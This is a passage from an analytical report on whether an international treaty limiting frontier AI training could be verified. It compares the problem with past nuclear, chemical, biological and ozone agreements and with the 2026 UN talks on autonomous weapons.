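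A study that Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so much important research could be done unmonitored. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and some of the most valuable show their full benefit only at scale. Researchers who needed more chips to confirm such ideas would be easier to detect. Inspectors could also look for undeclared methods in the code for all training on monitored chips.

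Verification is also easier because few people have the skills relevant to frontier research. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands. The United States has stationed inspectors in nuclear power plants since 1978, which is a precedent for the auditors in the MIRI draft. Companies could also have several employees certify that no banned work is under way. Whistleblowers could receive rewards, and their families could receive asylum. A US programme for reporting financial misconduct has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

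The formula for sampling chips shows roughly why the number of insiders matters. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each member of a team that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. In real teams these chances are not independent, since managers can choose loyal staff, but a larger team is still clearly more likely to produce a report.

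Automated research reduces the number of insiders. Scher expects AI systems to do much or all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than a team of scientists, so a secret project might need only chips and a capable model. But governments can monitor AI systems much more closely than they can monitor people, and without violating anyone's privacy. Software could scan everything the systems write for signs of banned research and alert a human only when it found some. This works only on chips that inspectors already monitor, so Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for a research ban as well.

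Making the research illegal would deter many people even if inspectors could not watch them all. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Most of the fall would come from law-abiding companies, and the ban would affect a government running a secret project much less.

### What is ready now?

The methods that governments could use soonest rely on people, paperwork and access to buildings. The most precise technical ones are years away.

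| Method | What it helps to check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Location of new chips | Feasible with today's supply chain, according to Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Satellite images | Undeclared data centres | Usable now for the largest sites |
| Site inspections and billing records | Declared chips and their use | Usable now, according to Ansari |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | All three questions | Usable at short notice, with uncertain reliability |
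| Network recorders and power sensors | Use of declared chips | Months of focused work for first devices, according to Harack and colleagues; still unproven against a determined state |
| Automated review of code and AI output | Research at declared organisations | Needs development to satisfy outside inspectors |
| Operation counters inside chips | Use of new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread, according to Ansari |

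*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a LessWrong overview by a self-described non-expert, argues that if governments agreed to pause training now, enforcement would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow permitted work to resume. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, since a data centre without power cannot train anything. A shutdown would be enormously disruptive, because the same data centres run the AI services that more than a billion people use.

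### How much would inspectors learn?

Inspectors who see more can be more confident that a country is complying, but they could also steal more secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, describes the ideal as proof of compliance that keeps both sides' most important secrets secure. American and Chinese officials would each worry that the other country's monitoring equipment contained hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest simple devices with published designs, which both sides could take apart and inspect. Physical limits on outgoing data would add protection.

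Limits on how much data a monitoring device can send out protect some secrets much better than others. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two million megabytes. If the device could send out one megabyte a day, copying the model would take almost 5,500 years. But a valuable training method might fit on a few pages, and a careless inspector could reveal it from memory. Automated checks reduce that risk, though people would still have to investigate unclear results.

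The tests create a similar difficulty. Inspectors want to keep their questions secret so that developers cannot prepare a model to pass them, but developers want to see the questions in case they are designed to extract information. If the tests were run in a neutral data centre, both sides could agree on what the tests may do and how much they may reveal, while the questions stayed private.

Military computing would be the most sensitive to inspect. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that later inspections reveal less about it. They expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify even after years of work. Exempting military data centres would be politically easier, but neither side could then tell what happened inside the other's.

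The MIRI paper acknowledges the danger that governments would abuse their monitoring powers. This risk depends on the method, and is small for whistleblower channels but large for monitoring software on scientists' devices. Limiting the rules to large data centres would protect most people's privacy, but the research findings above suggest that it would also miss important work.

Chinese and Western researchers are at least discussing these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure as complementary approaches. It concludes that an arrangement both countries could accept still needs research, testing and talks with officials and industry.

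### Detecting a violation and stopping one

Verification matters most when a violation is secret. In the repeated game described earlier, cooperation failed if cheating stayed hidden for more than six rounds. If inspectors have a 25% chance of discovering a secret project each month, they have an 82% chance of finding it within six months. With a 10% monthly chance, that falls to 47%. To deter cheating, inspectors must be likely to detect it early enough for others to respond, but they need not be certain to.

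Inspectors will also raise false alarms. If they monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly suspected 1% each month, they would have ten false cases a month to resolve. Baker and colleagues suggest a gradual response that starts with requests for clarification, moves to focused investigations and ends with a temporary shutdown of the chips in question. Inspectors would also have to work out whether a company had acted alone or with its government's support. Requiring governments to report violations in their territory would help, because a state that stayed silent about a large project would look complicit.

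Verification does not stop a government that breaks the treaty openly. If a country expelled inspectors and announced a huge training run, other states would know at once without better sensors. They would then have to choose among sanctions, export controls, resuming their own development, and force. Nuclear safeguards also separate inspection from punishment. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so other countries would not have to prove what is happening inside a closed building.

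Some hardware could combine the two tasks. Chips could stop working unless their licence was regularly renewed, so a country that left the treaty would gradually lose the use of them. The same mechanism would let a rival disable a country's data centres in a crisis. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger, but it would also let any one of them protect a violator by refusing.

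### Good enough for what?

Harack and colleagues make the strongest case that compliance could be verified. They assume that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms will improve quickly and that governments will use AI for their most secret work. Even so, they conclude that although nobody can verify rules on data-centre computing today, about five years of serious effort would make it possible. Human sources would add to the technical checks, so a violator would have to escape several kinds of detection at once. Ansari adds that equipment does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering.

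The pessimistic case is that computing capacity can be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors cannot find secret sites, they monitor only the computing that others choose to show them. Algorithms could also improve during five years of preparation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, as MIRI researchers assumed, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years. No satellite could pick out a site that small, and a handful of people could run it.

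The two sides disagree about whether dangerous AI development will continue to need more chips than anyone could hide. A research ban could help keep that number high by slowing progress. If the compute needed fell by only a sixth each year, the same project would still need about 4,000 chips after five years. But inspectors can enforce a research ban only if secret data centres are rare, and these stay easy to find only if the ban works, so a bad failure of either check would weaken the other.

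Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent violations indefinitely, because chips will become more plentiful and algorithms more efficient. They think it should be used to monitor the newest AI abilities while governments prepare defences. This supports a limit lasting several years, such as Finke's, more than a halt that might have to last for decades.

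## What do the nuclear, chemical, biological and ozone treaties show?

Governments have used treaties to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These agreements have been in force for decades, so they show how states behave after signing. The ozone treaty largely achieved its aim, but a founding member of the biological weapons treaty ran a vast secret weapons programme.

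### Nuclear weapons: how inspectors count

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, rests on an unequal bargain. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and not to pass the weapons on. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and gained a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology. Almost every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

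Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't observe a government's intentions, so they measure its nuclear material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon:

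| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Compounds such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They determine how often inspectors should check a site. A yearly visit may be enough for natural uranium, but it would come far too late for plutonium metal.

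At each plant, inspectors compare what should be there with what is there:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements, the result at a plant where no material had been diverted would be zero. But a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore add seals, cameras and more frequent checks. Inspectors of a data centre would similarly need more than a power sensor.

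The same method could be applied to AI. If the significant quantity were MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand H100 chips would have a conversion time of about 29 days, so monthly checks would barely be enough. Inspectors would have to continuously monitor a data centre with 10,000 chips, which could reach the limit in three days. The bigger difference is that 8 kg of plutonium will still be about one bomb's worth in fifty years, while the compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year.

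### Iraq and North Korea

Until the 1990s, the IAEA mostly checked the material and sites that governments declared. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the declared buildings took up little more than a quarter of the site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to accept far more intrusive inspections. The new teams uncovered three methods of enriching uranium and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that Iraq had never reported.

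Some of the clues that exposed Iraq's secret enrichment programme could also help reveal a secret data centre. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was much too large for one. Intelligence from other governments pointed them to further sites. On one visit, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back of a military camp. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and an AI treaty could not count on that kind of leverage over the United States or China.

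After Iraq exposed a gap in its inspections, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access so that they can look for undeclared activities. States can choose whether to accept it. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had the protocol in force in 2024. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137.

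The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* recounts that inspections in North Korea began in May 1992 and that samples soon suggested the country had more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the known facilities, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a separate uranium programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Inspectors later returned for a time, but they have had no access since 2009 and rely largely on satellite images, according to Global Issues' *IAEA 'deeply troubled' by DPRK nuclear reactor development* (2021).

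Other governments therefore had more than thirteen years between the referral and the test, but did not stop the programme. In the repeated game described earlier, quick detection deters cheating only because punishment follows automatically. The North Korean case suggests that an AI treaty should specify the response to a violation in advance, since governments may never agree on one afterwards.

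The Israeli and American air strikes on Iran present a newer difficulty, because a government asked to declare its data centres may now wonder whether it would be giving its rivals a list of targets. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025, five months after the strikes, inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. The status of Iran's stockpile of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium was unclear, and the agency said it could not ignore the stockpile. At 60% enrichment, the level Iran had reached, 400 kg contains about 240 kg of uranium-235, or more than nine significant quantities.

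The dispute also prevented agreement at the NPT's May 2026 review conference, the third in a row to end without one. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference worked by consensus, so the disagreement was enough to prevent any outcome document, but the treaty remains in force.

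Nine states now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them. The NPT helped to limit the number of nuclear states, but the United States also discouraged governments from building bombs by promising to defend allies such as Germany and Japan and by putting pressure on others such as South Korea and Taiwan.

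### What became of New START

The NPT left it to the nuclear powers to limit their own arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had already used, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

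No binding limit has replaced New START. Two days after it expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while Russia and the United States talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

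On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps to limit arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, so China has less reason to accept limits. The governments had yet to decide what the talks would be about, according to Averre's *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026).

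New START's expiry shows a risk in Finke's proposal for a five-year AI agreement. The deadline is meant to make governments negotiate the next stage, but New START expired without a replacement, and a government that hoped for a better deal ended up with none. China's reluctance also matters for an AI treaty, because a country that is behind will not want a treaty to freeze its position.

### Chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors

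Unlike the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same ban to all its parties. They must declare any chemical weapons and destroy them under supervision. They must also declare factories that make or use certain chemicals, since ingredients for nerve agents are also used to make products such as pesticides and plastics. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, check stockpiles and routinely visit industrial plants. By early 2013 they had carried out more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries.

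Any party can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The OPCW's executive council can block it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. That is almost the reverse of MIRI's draft, which gives the two leading powers a veto. However, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the power probably deters very little. Governments seem to have feared retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing.

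The convention's largest achievement is the destruction of every declared stockpile. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the OPCW verified that all of it was destroyed. The United States finished last, in July 2023 (OPCW, 2024). The final deadline had been April 2012, but destroying lethal chemicals proved slow and expensive, and other parties accepted the delay because they could see that the work was continuing.

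Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up, but it kept some weapons and went on using poison gas. Investigators blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia then used its Security Council veto to block an extension of the joint UN-OPCW investigation. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done this to a member.

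Syria's hidden weapons were found only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria regained its OPCW vote in July. Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), written for the Syrian state news agency, reports that Syria destroyed the first leftover missile under OPCW supervision in November. Inspectors had long suspected that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but in more than a decade of work there they had not proved where the rest of the weapons were. AI models would be easier to hide than rockets, although the chips that run them would not be.

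### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has more than 185 parties. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but provides no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

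Tens of thousands of people had worked on the programme for well over a decade. If each had had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, as in the earlier example of the GPT-4 team, exposure would have been almost certain within days. But fear, patriotism and strict division of the work kept nearly everyone quiet. Their silence is a serious warning for plans to enforce an AI research ban through whistleblowers, at least in countries where speaking to a foreign inspector could mean prison.

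In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed that year. It argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose secrets from its biodefence programme and its drug companies. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive.

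The American objection had some technical basis. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a state can destroy its stock before inspectors visit and regrow it from a small vial. AI algorithms and trained models are just as easy to copy and hide, but frontier training still needs thousands of chips. So a cap on training looks more like a nuclear or chemical agreement, while a ban on AI research looks more like the biological convention.

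### The ozone layer: a limit that tightened

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence and substitutes improved, the parties brought the cuts forward, and rich countries had to stop nearly all production and consumption by 1996, and poorer countries by 2010.

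The parties could act this fast because of an unusual rule. A two-thirds vote is enough to tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers, provided that the majority includes most of the rich countries voting and most of the poorer ones. The change then binds every party without new ratification. An AI treaty could use the same rule to lower a compute threshold. Neither the United States nor China could block the change alone, so both would probably be reluctant to accept the rule.

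Two other provisions brought in countries that might have stayed out. Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-parties, so a country outside the treaty risked losing its supply. A fund paid for by rich countries has approved more than $4 billion to cover the extra cost to poorer countries of switching to substitutes. Every UN member has joined. MIRI's draft borrows the trade restriction by banning chip sales to non-members, but it offers access to computing clusters instead of money.

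Atmospheric measurements revealed the best-known violation of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of this gas had risen by about a quarter since 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell sharply.

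Verification succeeded here because no government can keep a gas inside its borders. But scientists took more than five years to notice the rise and announce it. The ozone layer heals over decades, so the delay did limited harm. An AI training run, by contrast, takes weeks or months and releases nothing that a foreign monitoring station could identify.

The ozone treaty has the clearest result of the four. Its parties have phased out around 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and a UN scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

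### Would AI meet the same conditions?

| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable input | Plutonium, enriched uranium | Tonnes of known chemicals | Almost none | Gases in the air | Chips, for now |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, for leading chips |
| Substitute | Civilian power, allies' protection | Other weapons | Other weapons | Safer chemicals | Existing and specialised models |
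| Military value | Very high | Low for major powers | Low for major powers | Very little | High |
| Main developers | States | States, with ingredients from companies | States | Companies | Companies |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow | Very fast |

The strongest condition for an AI treaty is the concentration of suppliers, because the chip supply chain is a tighter bottleneck than any the four treaties had. AI also has a good measurable input for now, though better algorithms are making it less useful.

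The comparison with the ozone treaty is weaker on substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the chemicals that replaced them, so the phase-out opened a new market for it. A company that gave up frontier training could still sell its existing models and build specialised ones for medicine or transport. But investors have paid for the prospect of much more capable models, and nothing permitted under a halt would replace that.

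A weapon's military value probably matters most in whether states will give it up. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers considered them unreliable and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attack. The major powers gave up chemical weapons for similar reasons. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has given up its nuclear arsenal. A treaty to halt superintelligence would require more of the two leading countries than the NPT required of its most powerful members.

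States find it easier to give up a weapon before anyone has it, and superintelligence does not exist yet. In 1967 they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and that ban has held. But orbiting bombs offered little that ordinary missiles did not, whereas frontier models already write software, find security flaws and help armed forces choose targets. A treaty would have to separate forbidden AI from useful AI within a technology that governments are already using. States have not managed to agree on a similar line for autonomous weapons.

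Private developers are less of an obstacle than they first appear. The chemical industry helped to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted inspections in return for predictable rules and a better reputation. But the American drug industry resisted intrusive visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. AI companies are more like the drug companies, because much of their value lies in model weights and training methods that a thief could copy.

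AI differs from the earlier cases most in how fast it changes. The IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to adopt the Additional Protocol. At the rate MIRI assumed, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall by a factor of 729 in that time. The parties to an AI treaty would need to be able to change its thresholds by vote, as happened with the ozone timetable, and to find its gaps before a scandal revealed them.

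Four cases are too few to prove which condition determined the results, particularly since several conditions usually appeared together. CFCs, for example, had few producers, workable substitutes and hardly any military use. Inspectors alone do not explain the results. The Soviet Union broke a treaty that had no inspectors, but Syria broke one that had an experienced inspectorate.

### Scholars on the nuclear comparison

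Researchers who accept the comparison tend to rely on experience with inspections. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that enough preparation could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed. Scher and colleagues also compare the risks, writing that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many experts attribute to AI.

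Finke accepts part of the comparison. He thinks AI may pose an extinction risk, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and that regulating it would require economic sacrifice, as environmental rules do. He thinks governments accepted IAEA inspections, which were unprecedented in their intrusiveness, because they strongly believed that nuclear war would be intolerable. If he is right, governments become willing to accept inspectors because they fear the technology, and better monitoring equipment will not make them willing.

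Others think the comparison is misleading. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. Nobody could sensibly ban a technology with so many uses. This is a strong objection to a treaty on AI in general, but a weaker one to a limit on the largest training runs, which would still allow other uses of AI, just as a ban on enriching uranium to weapons grade still allows nuclear power.

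Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, rejected an IAEA for AI in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). They argued that the danger of nuclear weapons is well understood, while claims that AI threatens human existence are more speculative. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear bomb could do, and no comparable event has settled the argument about superintelligence.

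The ozone treaty suggests that governments do not always need such proof. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the hole over Antarctica. But they started with a partial cut in CFCs, and industry was already working on substitutes, so a mistake would have cost them fairly little.

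## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, in the longest-running attempt to write binding rules for a use of AI. In November 2026 they again failed to open treaty negotiations, although most participating governments wanted to. The talks show how states behave when a proposed rule would restrict an AI system that their armed forces want.

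### What the rules would cover

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A UN group of government experts agreed on a more precise description in September 2026. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Under this description, a drone that patrols an area and attacks any vehicle matching a stored profile would be an autonomous weapon, but a missile that steers itself towards a tank would not be if a soldier chose the tank and when to fire.

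A ban on all autonomous weapons would be hard to defend. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would react too slowly. The leading proposal therefore bans only some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. It comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. The ban would cover weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that target people directly, such as a drone that hunts for infantry by itself. States could keep others, such as the anti-missile guns, under restrictions that might limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack.

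Supporters of new rules argue that the law of war assumes human judgement. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. If a machine chooses the target, it is harder to say who is responsible for a mistake. Russia replies that existing law covers these weapons. The United States argues that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Both countries also have a military reason to resist new rules, because an enemy can jam the radio link that a remotely piloted drone needs, while a drone that chooses its own targets can continue without one.

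### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026. Supporters of a treaty often cite this success, but blinding lasers were much less useful to armies than autonomous drones are.

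Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties then created an expert group open to all of them and have reconvened it every year since. The group's instructions have changed slowly. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a United Nations document. In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so that no party had to agree in advance that the result would be a treaty.

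Support for negotiations grew during this work. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries were ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, and more than 70 were ready a year later. But the forum remained slow. According to the monitoring project Reaching Critical Will, the parties skipped the general debate at their 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes.

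The experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. They recommended that weapons remain under responsible human command, that users be able to switch them off where feasible, and that states guard against both bias in AI models and people's tendency to trust machines too much. But they did not agree on what to prohibit. The ICRC complained that the final text left out a ban on unpredictable weapons despite broad support for one.

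### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments arrived in Geneva on 16 November with different plans for the next stage. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft treaty within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested two years, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

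| Plan | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but its account of the main events matches other reports. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had placed all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

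Supporters of a treaty then gave up the requirement that the result be a protocol, and at about two o'clock on Saturday morning they were offering only to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message to the conference. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

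The Associated Press confirmed in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that governments agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The expert group will recommend whether the text should become a protocol, which the parties can adopt only by consensus. The group will meet for 20 days over the two years, fewer than the seven countries had wanted in 2027 alone.

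The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Nakamitsu's view is reasonable, since the experts have moved from discussing possible measures to the elements of an instrument, and now to the instrument itself. But Guterres and the ICRC had called in 2023 for binding rules by 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026), they repeated the appeal in August 2026 and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people on their own.

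### Large majorities and a smaller summit

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its resolutions show how isolated the opponents are. All members vote first in its disarmament committee, and the full Assembly votes later. The committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in each of the past four years:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
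| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The vote totals have barely changed, but the United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025 and 2026. The resolutions have also become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, whereas in 2026 it called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating.

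A vote for a resolution commits a government to little, so the 163 states that voted in favour would not necessarily all join a treaty. During the Geneva conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, but Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*.

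China abstained in the 2026 committee vote. It has said it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its 2022 definition of that term covers only weapons that cannot be switched off once launched. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and give up almost nothing.

Support for voluntary principles has fallen too. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration on matters such as human responsibility, testing and training. The United States and China did not sign, although both had endorsed a similar call at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If the two powers will not sign even a non-binding declaration, softer wording alone will probably not persuade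 them to accept a treaty.

### How consensus works as a veto

Under the CCW's consensus rule, an objection from any of the 128 parties can block a proposal. If each party were 99% likely to accept a text, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 28% (0.99¹²⁸). Real objections are not independent (Belarus often votes with Russia, for example), but the calculation shows why a text with broad approval can still fail.

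The rule also applies to procedure, so a government that dislikes a proposed ban can dispute the agenda, the instructions to the experts or a single verb without ever voting against protecting civilians. In Geneva, the Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Other delegations could only offer weaker wording or leave without an agreement.

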